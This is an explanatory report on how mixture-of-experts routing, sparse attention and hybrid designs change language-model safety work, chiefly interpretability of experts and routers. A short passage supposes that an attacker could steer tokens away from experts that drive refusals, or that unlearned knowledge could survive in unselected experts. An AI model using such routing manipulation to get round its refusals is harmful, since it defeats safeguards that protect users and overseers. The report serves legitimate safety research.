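# Safety consequences of mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and hybrid architectures in frontier language models

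## The designs and how they differ from a dense transformer

Mixture-of-experts layers, sparse attention and hybrid architectures reduce the computation a large language model does for each piece of text. A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all such models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In a dense transformer, the original form, every token passes through all of the network's parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights) and can draw on every earlier token. Few of the strongest models with downloadable weights are still dense transformers.

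Developers adopted these designs to save computation and memory. But safety researchers learned much of what they know about language models from dense ones, including how to read their internals, how to remove dangerous knowledge and which attacks work. So it matters exactly which parts of these designs are different.

### The dense transformer

Inside a transformer each token has a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector travels up a stack of layers, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (FFN), and if $x$ is the token's vector, then apart from some rescaling the layer does this:

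$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FFN}(x).$$

The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. The feed-forward networks contain most of a dense model's parameters.

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To process token number $t$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to $t$, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

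$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own queries.

The sum over $s$ makes attention computationally demanding. Token $t$ needs $t$ comparisons, so a text of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ per head and layer. That is about half a million comparisons for a thousand tokens and about half a trillion for a million. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the quadratic computation needed to read a prompt from the memory needed to store keys and values, which grows only in proportion to the text but is often just as much of a problem. Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so it keeps them in memory, in the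 key-value cache, for later tokens to use.

A common arrangement caches eight sets of keys and values per layer. Each key and value is 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number, so every token takes up 4,096 bytes in every layer. In a model with 61 layers, the cache for a single conversation of a million tokens would fill about 250 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an explainer from the company that hosts most open models, identifies agents as the users most affected. An agent works through a long task with tools, and each tool's output is added to the context, so every later token requires extra computation to attend to it.

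### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer leaves attention alone and changes the feed-forward part. In place of one large network it has many small ones, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. With $E_i$ for expert number $i$ and $w_i$ for a vector that the router has learned for that expert, a typical current version is

$$s_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x), \qquad T = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the largest } s_i + b_i,$$

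$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $b_i$ is a small correction described below, and $y$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Designs differ in the scoring function. Older routers made the scores of all experts sum to one, so one expert's score could rise only if others fell. The Chinese developer MiniMax explains in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that it dropped this constraint so that several experts could score high at once.

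Suppose a layer has 128 experts and runs 8 of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector from the attention step with each of its 128 learned vectors to get 128 scores. If the eight highest scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and four times 0.5, and the corrections are all zero, the router divides each score by their sum, 5, to get weights of 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.12 and four times 0.10. Each of the eight experts runs on the same vector, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions. The other 120 experts do no computation. A very small change in the vector can swap one expert for another, because an expert with a score of 0.50 supplies a tenth of the output while one with 0.49 supplies none. The next layer has its own router, which selects from 128 other experts.

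The word "expert" is a little misleading. Nobody assigns an expert a subject, and what each one ends up doing depends on training.

Activating 8 of 128 experts uses the same amount of compute as activating 2 of 32, if the experts are sized suitably, but it allows about 1.4 trillion different combinations of experts instead of 496. MiniMax compared the two settings in small models with 2 billion active parameters out of 17.8 billion, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Using more, smaller experts raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 19.6 to 24.1, and on the programming test HumanEval from 29.7 to 32.5. It made almost no difference on the general-knowledge test MMLU (39.8 against 40.2). The exact gaps are not very reliable because each setting was run only once and at a small scale, but other developers have also moved towards more and smaller experts.

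An MoE model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters, which are all those it stores, and its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how best to configure experts, includes a series of small models in which one design always uses 4.6 million parameters per token. Its total rises from 4.6 million in the dense version to 222 million when one expert in 64 is active. Both counts exclude the table that turns tokens into vectors. (The total grows about 48-fold, not 64-fold, because the number of attention parameters stays the same.) Computation depends on the active parameters, but memory depends on the total, since the next token may need any of the experts. This makes MoE models cheap to run for a company with many users and a large cluster, but much less so for one person with one machine.

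Some experts, called shared experts, bypass routing and run for every token, so that separate experts do not each have to learn the processing that all text needs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its current model family, describes layers with one shared expert and, in the larger model, 384 routed experts, six of which run for each token.

Training must also keep the router from overusing a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so it scores higher and gets still more tokens, while others hardly learn. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because the experts are on different chips and the other chips sit idle until the busiest one finishes. The older remedy is a training penalty for uneven use. DeepSeek relies mainly on the correction $b_i$ in the formula above, which goes up for underused experts and down for overused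 ones. It affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek also keeps a very weak penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. MiniMax learns its corrections along with the other parameters. If anything, balancing works against experts that specialise in one subject, since a long document on that subject would overload them.

The first three MoE layers of DeepSeek's larger model assign experts by a fixed formula that depends only on the token's identity, so the same token goes to the same experts in every context.

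During training, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the model's error. These always occurred together with extreme values in the MoE layers, which the routing itself seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The engineers stabilized training by picking the experts with a slightly out-of-date copy of the parameters whenever a jump occurred, and by capping the extreme values. They write that they do not yet have a full theoretical account of why either method works, which matters when assessing how routing affects safety.

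### Cheaper attention

A sparse attention layer computes the same weighted average as ordinary attention, but over a subset of the earlier text. The simplest version is a sliding window, which covers only the most recent tokens. More flexible versions use an indexer, a small scoring network that rates the earlier entries, and the main attention reads only the highest-rated ones. This selection reduces computation but does not by itself reduce storage, because later tokens may use entries that the current one skipped, so DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighbouring entries into summaries. DeepSeek reports that, at a context of one million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, which already had sparse attention. V4's cache is about 2% of the 250 gigabytes given above for the ordinary arrangement, or some 5 gigabytes, although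 nearly a factor of two of that reduction comes from storing the numbers at lower precision.

Linear attention and state-space layers eliminate the growing cache. They compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size block of numbers, which they update with each new token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how this works in Kimi Delta Attention, a layer developed by the Chinese company Moonshot AI and used in the model the report covers. The layer looks up what its memory holds under the new token's key, compares that with the new value, and writes in only the difference, while old content gradually fades. The millionth token therefore takes the same time and memory to process as the thousandth. However, Tan and colleagues note that the model can no longer retrieve an individual earlier token directly. Mainly for this reason, developers rarely use such layers alone. They build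 hybrids, often with three of these layers for each layer of full attention, so that some layers can still retrieve earlier tokens directly.

Two of the largest models also alter the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel streams per token instead of one and mixes them at each layer under constraints that keep the signal from growing out of control. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), these let a layer select from the outputs of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary transformer gives it only their sum. Many interpretability methods read from the residual stream, so changes to it may matter more for them than its prominence in the technical reports suggests.

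### Who uses what late in 2026

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba surveyed the public documentation of 59 model releases up to 22 September 2026. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, but nine of the 25 classifiable releases from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026. Their definition of a mixture is broad and includes models that only alternate full attention with sliding-window attention. They chose the releases by judgement and did not weight them by use, so the proportions are rough, but the increase is clear enough.

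The table gives the sizes of prominent open-weight models. The figures for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, come from OpenAI's model card. The name of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B includes its rounded sizes.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Attention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 69 linear-attention layers, 24 full | *Kimi K3* model card |
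| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | three linear-attention layers to one full | Tan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | sparse layers alternating with heavily compressed ones | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | sparse | Tan and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% | 3 full layers, 57 sparse | Tan and colleagues |
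| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% | full | Tan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | sparse layers alternating with heavily compressed ones | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | sliding window alternating with full | OpenAI's model card |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (Google) | 26 billion | 4 billion | 15% | sliding window, with a full layer every few | model name; Tan and colleagues |

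All nine are MoE models, and eight of them use less than a fifteenth of their parameters on each token. The routing is even sparser than the parameter counts suggest, because attention and shared experts always run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates one routed expert in 64 and Kimi K3 one in 56 (16 of 896, besides two shared ones), compared with one in 16 in the 128-expert example. Moonshot, writing as Kimi (2026), calls routing and optimisation "first-order challenges" at this level of sparsity and advises running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerator chips. The company has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, describes as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the initial training on text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters, so results about K3's architecture should carry over.

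There is no such agreement on attention. *K2-Horizon* (2026) keeps full attention in every layer, and its developers place it first or second among open-weight models on most agent and coding tests at its release. Dense feed-forward layers also still seem to be in use. Tan and colleagues list a single size and no active count for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B, so it appears to run all its parameters for every token. It uses the same three-to-one mixture of recurrent and full attention as the larger model in its family. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September, has two active parameter counts, 8 billion while it reads a prompt and 16 billion while it writes. All eleven leading open models in the survey have some way to look up stored tokens or blocks of them, so none relies on a fixed-size memory alone.

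The savings in computation and memory follow from the designs and are easy to believe, but the developers' figures don't cleanly show how much the designs improve quality per unit of computation. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot reports that the new model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, which has one trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active (*Kimi K2*, 2025). But that gain is for the new architecture together with better data and training recipes. DeepSeek's comparison has the same weakness. Before post-training, V4-Flash outperforms the much larger V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks (though not on MATH or the coding test BigCodeBench), and the company attributes this to improvements in architecture, data and training combined.

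Much less is public about the most capable models. The survey by Tan and colleagues covers 14 model families with published architectures, which do not include Claude, GPT or Gemini. Google described Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers but did not disclose their size or number of experts. For the current flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, outsiders do not know the total or active parameters, the number of experts, how the routers work, or whether any layers use sparse or linear attention. Companies under the same cost pressure have probably not all stayed with dense transformers, and gpt-oss shows that OpenAI can build an alternative, but this is a guess about the flagship models. Almost all the public evidence about safety comes from open-weight models, most of them Chinese and many far smaller than those in the table, so applying it to Claude or GPT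 requires extrapolation.

### What else changes

MiniMax has changed its attention design twice. Its early 2025 models were hybrids with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. M2 returned to full attention in every layer, and M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. According to the M2 report, MiniMax dropped the hybrid design because clear deficits in multi-step reasoning appeared at a larger scale. The hybrids had seemed to match full attention on the standard benchmarks.

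The company then tested a milder change on M2. It replaced part of the full attention with sliding windows and continued training for up to trillions of tokens. On MMLU the full-attention model scored 85.5 and the windowed model 85.6, and on MATH both scored 60.3. Testing on those two benchmarks alone would have missed large losses elsewhere. On a retrieval test that asks for the most common words in a text, both models scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the score fell from 90 with full attention to 72 with windows. Translation into a language that the model had to learn from material in its context fell from 44.8 to 27.2. After fine-tuning the results were more mixed, and the windowed model scored higher on some shorter agent tasks.

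These tests measure ability, not safety, and MiniMax was looking for this kind of loss. Developers give safety properties less attention when they pick an architecture, and those properties are harder to score. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* makes a related complaint about Kimi K3, that Moonshot reports benchmark scores up to a million tokens but not the measurements that would show whether the new mechanism produces those scores.

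These designs could affect four areas of safety. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's outputs by the computations inside it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and keeps the rest. Robustness is how well a model's safe behaviour withstands hostile prompts or tampering with its weights. Failure behaviour covers when a model makes mistakes and whether they resemble those its developers know how to test for.

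Developers chose these designs to reduce cost, but the designs may also affect safety, and not always for the worse. A small expert might be easier to explain than one huge feed-forward network, although the router might also need explaining. Knowledge that unlearning seems to have removed might remain in experts that the router no longer selects. An attacker might steer tokens away from the experts that matter for refusing a request. In sparse attention, an indexer might skip an instruction in a long document that should have stopped the model.

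## Are experts easier to interpret than dense layers?

Attempts to explain what a feed-forward network computes usually start with its neurons, the numbers it produces between its two matrix multiplications. Alibaba's dense model Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons in each layer, while each expert in its MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 and runs only on the tokens that the router sends it. Researchers hope that such small networks are easier to explain. Experiments mostly support this for single neurons, although part of the advantage probably comes from how researchers measured it. What a whole expert does is much harder to describe neatly.

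### Superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each concept is found by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers in its direction and adding the results. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later layer that ignores negative values gets the right answer. If the first two concepts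 are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of those two concepts registers at half its strength. But if each concept occurs independently in one token out of a hundred, those two occur together in only one token out of ten thousand, so the network can represent a third concept with little interference. This makes the neurons harder to interpret, since the first one is now active for all three concepts.

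Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two concepts lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws this distinction and warns that a successful probe does not prove superposition either.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons. Suppose the concept is "this token is a superscript in a formula". The researcher collects tokens that are superscripts ($y=1$) and tokens that are not ($y=0$), ranks every neuron $h_j$ by

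$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|,$$

and trains the classifier on the top $k$. A neuron that averages 3.0 on superscripts and 0.1 elsewhere may do the job alone. If the model represents superscripts with forty neurons, each of which also responds to other things, the probe does badly at $k=1$ and improves as $k$ grows. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the flagged tokens are right) with recall (how many of the real cases the probe flags):

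$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a list. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

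The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$, and TopK sets all but its few largest entries to zero. An SAE with three dictionary entries, trained on the two-neuron layer above, could recover the three directions, one entry per concept. Researchers call these entries features, and usually have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation.

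### Cleaner neurons

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studied toy models that had to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense model had all 20 dimensions in one network, while the MoE models divided them into 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 10 of 2 or 20 of 1. The dense model packed the most features into each dimension, and MoE models with more experts packed fewer. This is because features in different experts share no dimensions, so they cannot interfere.

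The abstract attributes the effect to the ratio of active to total experts, but this comparison barely varies the ratio. It runs 1 expert of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20, so what it tests is the number and size of the experts. The measure itself has an ambiguity too. With $m$ dimensions per expert and $k$ active experts, it is

$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert^2}{m},$$

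and the definition of $p_e$ is both the probability that expert $e$ runs and its average normalised weight. These agree when one expert runs at a time. When several run, the weights already sum to one, and dividing by $k$ again would lower the score whatever the experts had learned. Also, by "more monosemantic" Chaudhari and colleagues mean only that there is less superposition, not that neurons line up with concepts. And the dense model reconstructed its inputs better, by about 0.03 to 0.08 in loss, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In other words, superposition was useful to it.

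The evidence from real language models is stronger. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, probed six dense and six MoE models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 code elements and 10 simple text properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They trained probes on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons in every layer, and in every expert of the MoE models, and reported results from the best-performing layer or expert for each concept.

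A single expert neuron often did almost as well as 64 of them. Single dense neurons did much worse, and the gap between the two kinds of model was widest at $k=1$. To check that the MoE models were not simply larger, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both store about seven billion parameters and the dense one uses about seven times as many for each token, but OLMoE's neurons still scored clearly higher. (The two models share a developer, not a training set.)

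Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the number in the layer, so a smaller value means sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, at 0.25, beat comparable dense models but scored noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 0.06. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are both below 0.02. Their neurons would be cleaner still if the trend continued, but the study included no models that sparse.

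### What the probe scores leave out

The probe on an expert gets only the tokens that the router sent there. Herbst and colleagues chose this to examine the representation inside the expert, and they acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. The dense neurons had no such filter. Suppose a neuron responds to both superscripts and French articles. In a dense model, its responses to French articles would lower its probe score for superscripts. In an MoE model whose router sends French to other experts, the same neuron would appear to respond only to superscripts.

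The search was also much wider in the MoE models. The figures below are based on the model sizes that Herbst and colleagues list, and the last column assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Networks to choose from | Neurons to choose from | Average tokens per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 0.35 million | 5,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 0.35 million | 5,000 |
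| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3.7 million | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 625 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 768 | 2.2 million | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 4.7 million | 312 |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reported score is the best of 6,144 experts, each tested on a quarter of its tokens, or about 78 on average. Some experts will do well by luck. A more systematic problem is that Herbst and colleagues balanced the positive and negative tokens before the filter, so an expert's sample may not be balanced. If an expert gets four superscripts for every non-superscript token, a classifier that always answers "superscript" has an F1 of 0.89, so picking the best expert favours samples skewed this way.

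Recall has the same limitation. If an expert received a tenth of all superscripts and had a neuron that detected every one it received, that neuron would have a recall of 1.0, even though the other nine tenths were processed elsewhere in the model.

It is hard to say how much of the result holds up. Mixtral has almost as many neurons as Qwen3-30B-A3B and scores lower, so the number of candidate neurons does not explain the trend. But Mixtral also has the fewest experts and the weakest filter, so the trend with sparsity could partly reflect how much the router filters the tokens before probing. A fairer test would run the dense probes on the same filtered tokens, or set an expert's neurons to zero on tokens it never processed and score it on all of them. The filter partly reflects a real difference, because an expert's neuron does not run on the other tokens. A person who sees it fire can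 therefore ignore those tokens, but has to look in more places for each concept.

A different kind of test gives a similar result. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used probes to pick the best neuron for each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It almost never did in dense models, but it did for 20.1% of phrases in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model. The figure was 75.6% for the features of a transcoder trained on a dense model, so expert neurons still do far worse than transcoder features on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that MoE models do better than dense ones because they have many more neurons, a simpler explanation than sparse routing. They also found that dense neurons are more interpretable than commonly thought. In late layers of the dense models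 they tested, around half or more of all transcoder activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

Very little of this evidence comes from matched comparisons, in which the models differ in architecture but share data and, as far as possible, size. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, come closest. They trained small dense and MoE models on the same ten billion tokens of science and code, with about the same computation per token. Then they looked at the 768 numbers that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. A language model described each number from 20 passages that made it large and judged how well the description fitted 20 new ones ($r$). To penalise vague descriptions, they also measured how well a description of some other number fitted ($q$), and calculated

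$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r-q}{1-q}.$$

The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard MoE 0.268. Descriptions of the MoE's coordinates fitted well ($r=0.630$), but so did the wrong descriptions ($q=0.495$). A random rotation of the same vectors scored 0.289, which suggests that the MoE's coordinates have no special meaning. This is consistent with the probing results, which concern neurons inside an expert, before the layer sums the selected experts' outputs. However, many interpretability tools read the residual stream, where the MoE's advantage seems to be gone.

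### Mixed experts

Herbst and colleagues went on to argue that an analyst can label whole experts instead of neurons. They scanned up to two million tokens, collected the 40 passages in which each expert contributed most to the residual stream, and gave 20 of them to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. A second model then used the description to distinguish ten other passages that strongly activated the expert from ten that activated other experts. Its F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. The descriptions were narrow. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues patent and legal text, and one in Qwen3 handles the administrative geography of Iran.

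They also tested the descriptions on new sentences. For an expert that completes idioms, for example, they would use "We need to address the elephant in the room" and measure how much the expert raised the score of "room". Experts were usually among the eight largest contributors in their layer on sentences written for them. On sentences written for other experts, the router left them out 80% of the time. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts and random selection would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time.

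Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about experts. They trained or borrowed SAEs for OLMoE and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and found, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would pick it. They then sorted all the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. If an expert handled one coherent domain, its 20 features should all be in one cluster. If they were a random assortment, they should occupy about

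$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

Eleven is closer to chance than to one, but one is a harsh standard. With 50 clusters, a subject like programming probably takes up several, so even a pure programming expert would not score one. A typical expert's features are about as varied as 20 drawn at random from only 14 or 15 of the clusters, which by the same formula would also occupy about eleven. That is much more focused than chance but still far too varied for a short label. Lasy and colleagues also let each feature count for only one expert, which could have made the sets look more or less mixed than they are.

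They give two reasons why training would produce such mixtures. First, as with superposition in neurons, an expert can handle both herbs and preprocessor directives without confusing them because the two almost never occur together. Second, load balancing discourages experts from specialising in one subject.

Longer descriptions do better. Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from its 45 most informative features. A second model then used the description to predict which passages contained tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The average F1 on gpt-oss-20b was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a lookup table of each expert's most frequent tokens and 0.26 for always answering yes. On OLMoE, the descriptions scored 0.60 and the lookup table 0.34. Even so, precision on gpt-oss-20b was only about 0.47, so more than half of the second model's assignments of passages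 to experts were wrong.

The two sets of findings can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. An expert with a thousand neurons might have a few hundred that each respond to one thing in program code and a few hundred that each respond to one thing in recipes. Each of those neurons would be easy to interpret, but the expert as a whole would handle both subjects, and the router would select it for both. Lasy and colleagues point out that Chaudhari measured the experts' weights in toy models, not the routing.

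Researchers still disagree about how well short labels describe experts. Lasy and colleagues repeated Herbst's labelling method with their own scoring and got 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where 19% of the experts scored exactly zero. They note that this does not directly contradict Herbst's scores above 0.8, because Herbst used a more lenient judge and equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so that always answering yes would score 0.67. A more important difference seems to be that Herbst's labels and tests both come from the 40 passages where an expert contributed most, while an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of every two million tokens. Such labels may well describe an expert's strongest contributions but miss most of what it does.

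In one failure reported by Herbst and colleagues, an OLMoE expert was labelled as predicting the second half of common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". The other passages included the beginnings of "jungle" and "Answers", file paths and web addresses. Herbst and colleagues attribute the error to the labelling model fixing on the most frequent case, but an expert that responds to several unrelated things would give the same result. In another failure, a Qwen3 expert labelled as responding to philosophical and legal propositions turned out to fire on explanations and causal reasoning in general, which is broader than the label but still a single category.

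An intermediate picture comes from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, who asked what experts write and not what makes the router pick them. An MoE layer adds up its experts' outputs $u_j$ with weights $g_j$, so an SAE feature on that sum splits exactly into one contribution per expert:

$$f_i = \sum_{j} g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that the SAE uses to detect feature $i$. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest contributor supplied on average 51% of a feature's activation, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. In each of the three layers they studied, more than half of the roughly one million features had exactly one main contributor.

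Some experts look quite specialised. For one of them, 86.7% of the features it dominated were about Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. The matching share was 78.1% for a geometry expert and 59.1% for an expert on arithmetic and polynomials. But another expert combined algorithms with exercise and health, the sort of mixture that Lasy and colleagues describe. Zhuo and colleagues picked the four experts they scored after seeing what the features were about, so those percentages are not typical. Their model also has 128 experts per layer, against 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE, which leaves room for narrower experts. The two groups studied different models, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from measuring outputs instead of routing.

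For safety work, a short label on an expert is a reason to examine that expert more closely, but it isn't a reliable description. For example, an expert whose removal changes refusals probably has unrelated functions too.

### Using the router as an index

Even if the router's choices are hard to explain, they may be useful for finding features. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. The router picks eight experts for each token, and only their dictionaries are used, each supplying up to four features. Bistras and Johnson trained the dictionaries on ten million tokens and measured how much of the variance in the experts' outputs they could reproduce, compared with three alternatives that could also use up to 32 features per token.

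| How a token's dictionaries are chosen | Reconstructing outputs | Predicting outputs from inputs |
|---|---|---|
| By expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank in the router's scores, 8,192 features each | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank in the router's scores, 512 features each | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| By expert, with identities shuffled for each text | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The gap between 0.518 and 0.387 overstates what the router contributes, because under shuffling every dictionary has to learn a bit of every expert. The fairer comparison is with the second row, which has the same number of features, and there the advantage is 0.038. Some of that advantage is geometric, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down the output. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much. They also did not test whether the features mean anything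 to people, or whether the model still works when the dictionaries replace the experts. They studied one layer, and training took at least 10% longer than for the larger rank-based dictionaries. They disclose that they had seen the expert-based results before training the alternatives, and that they had used the evaluation data during development.

Other researchers build the structure into the model from the start. The paper by Mankash and colleagues was mainly about such a design, in which every selected expert reads the whole vector but may write to only one fixed coordinate of the output, so two experts never overwrite each other within a layer. Its coordinates scored 0.523 for specificity, about the same as an SAE trained on the dense model (0.489) and about twice the standard MoE's 0.268. But it was a worse language model than the standard MoE. Its loss was 2.417, compared with 2.22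 for the standard MoE and 2.452 for the dense model, so it kept only about 15% of the improvement that sparse routing brought. (The standard MoE also had a third more parameters than the new design.) A developer who adopted MoE layers to get a better model for the same computation would have little reason to choose this design.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, avoid the trade by leaving the original model's training alone. They replace a layer of a finished dense model with a mixture of tens of thousands of tiny experts, 86,015 in the case of Llama-3.2-3B. This is affordable because all the experts share one matrix $D$ and differ only in how they scale its outputs. With $z$ for the hidden activations, $a$ for the sparse expert weights, $C$ for the table of scalings and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the layer computes

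$$y = (C^{\top} a) \odot (D^{\top} z).$$

In models of up to three billion parameters, these mixtures reproduced the original layers more accurately than transcoders at the same sparsity, and did about as well on interpretability tests. Even Kimi K3, with 896 experts per layer, has far fewer than 86,015. Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which routing became easier to interpret with very many experts, but note that this takes more experts than is efficient for performance.

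### Tracing a computation through the router

Circuit tracing tries to explain a single output by following its causes back through the model. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the method for a dense model, the result is a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the scores of possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

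$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ combines what $s$ writes, what $t$ reads and the derivative of everything in between, which the method freezes at its value for this particular prompt.

A derivative measures the effect of very small changes, so it doesn't show when a slightly larger change would make the router replace an expert just above its cutoff with one just below it.

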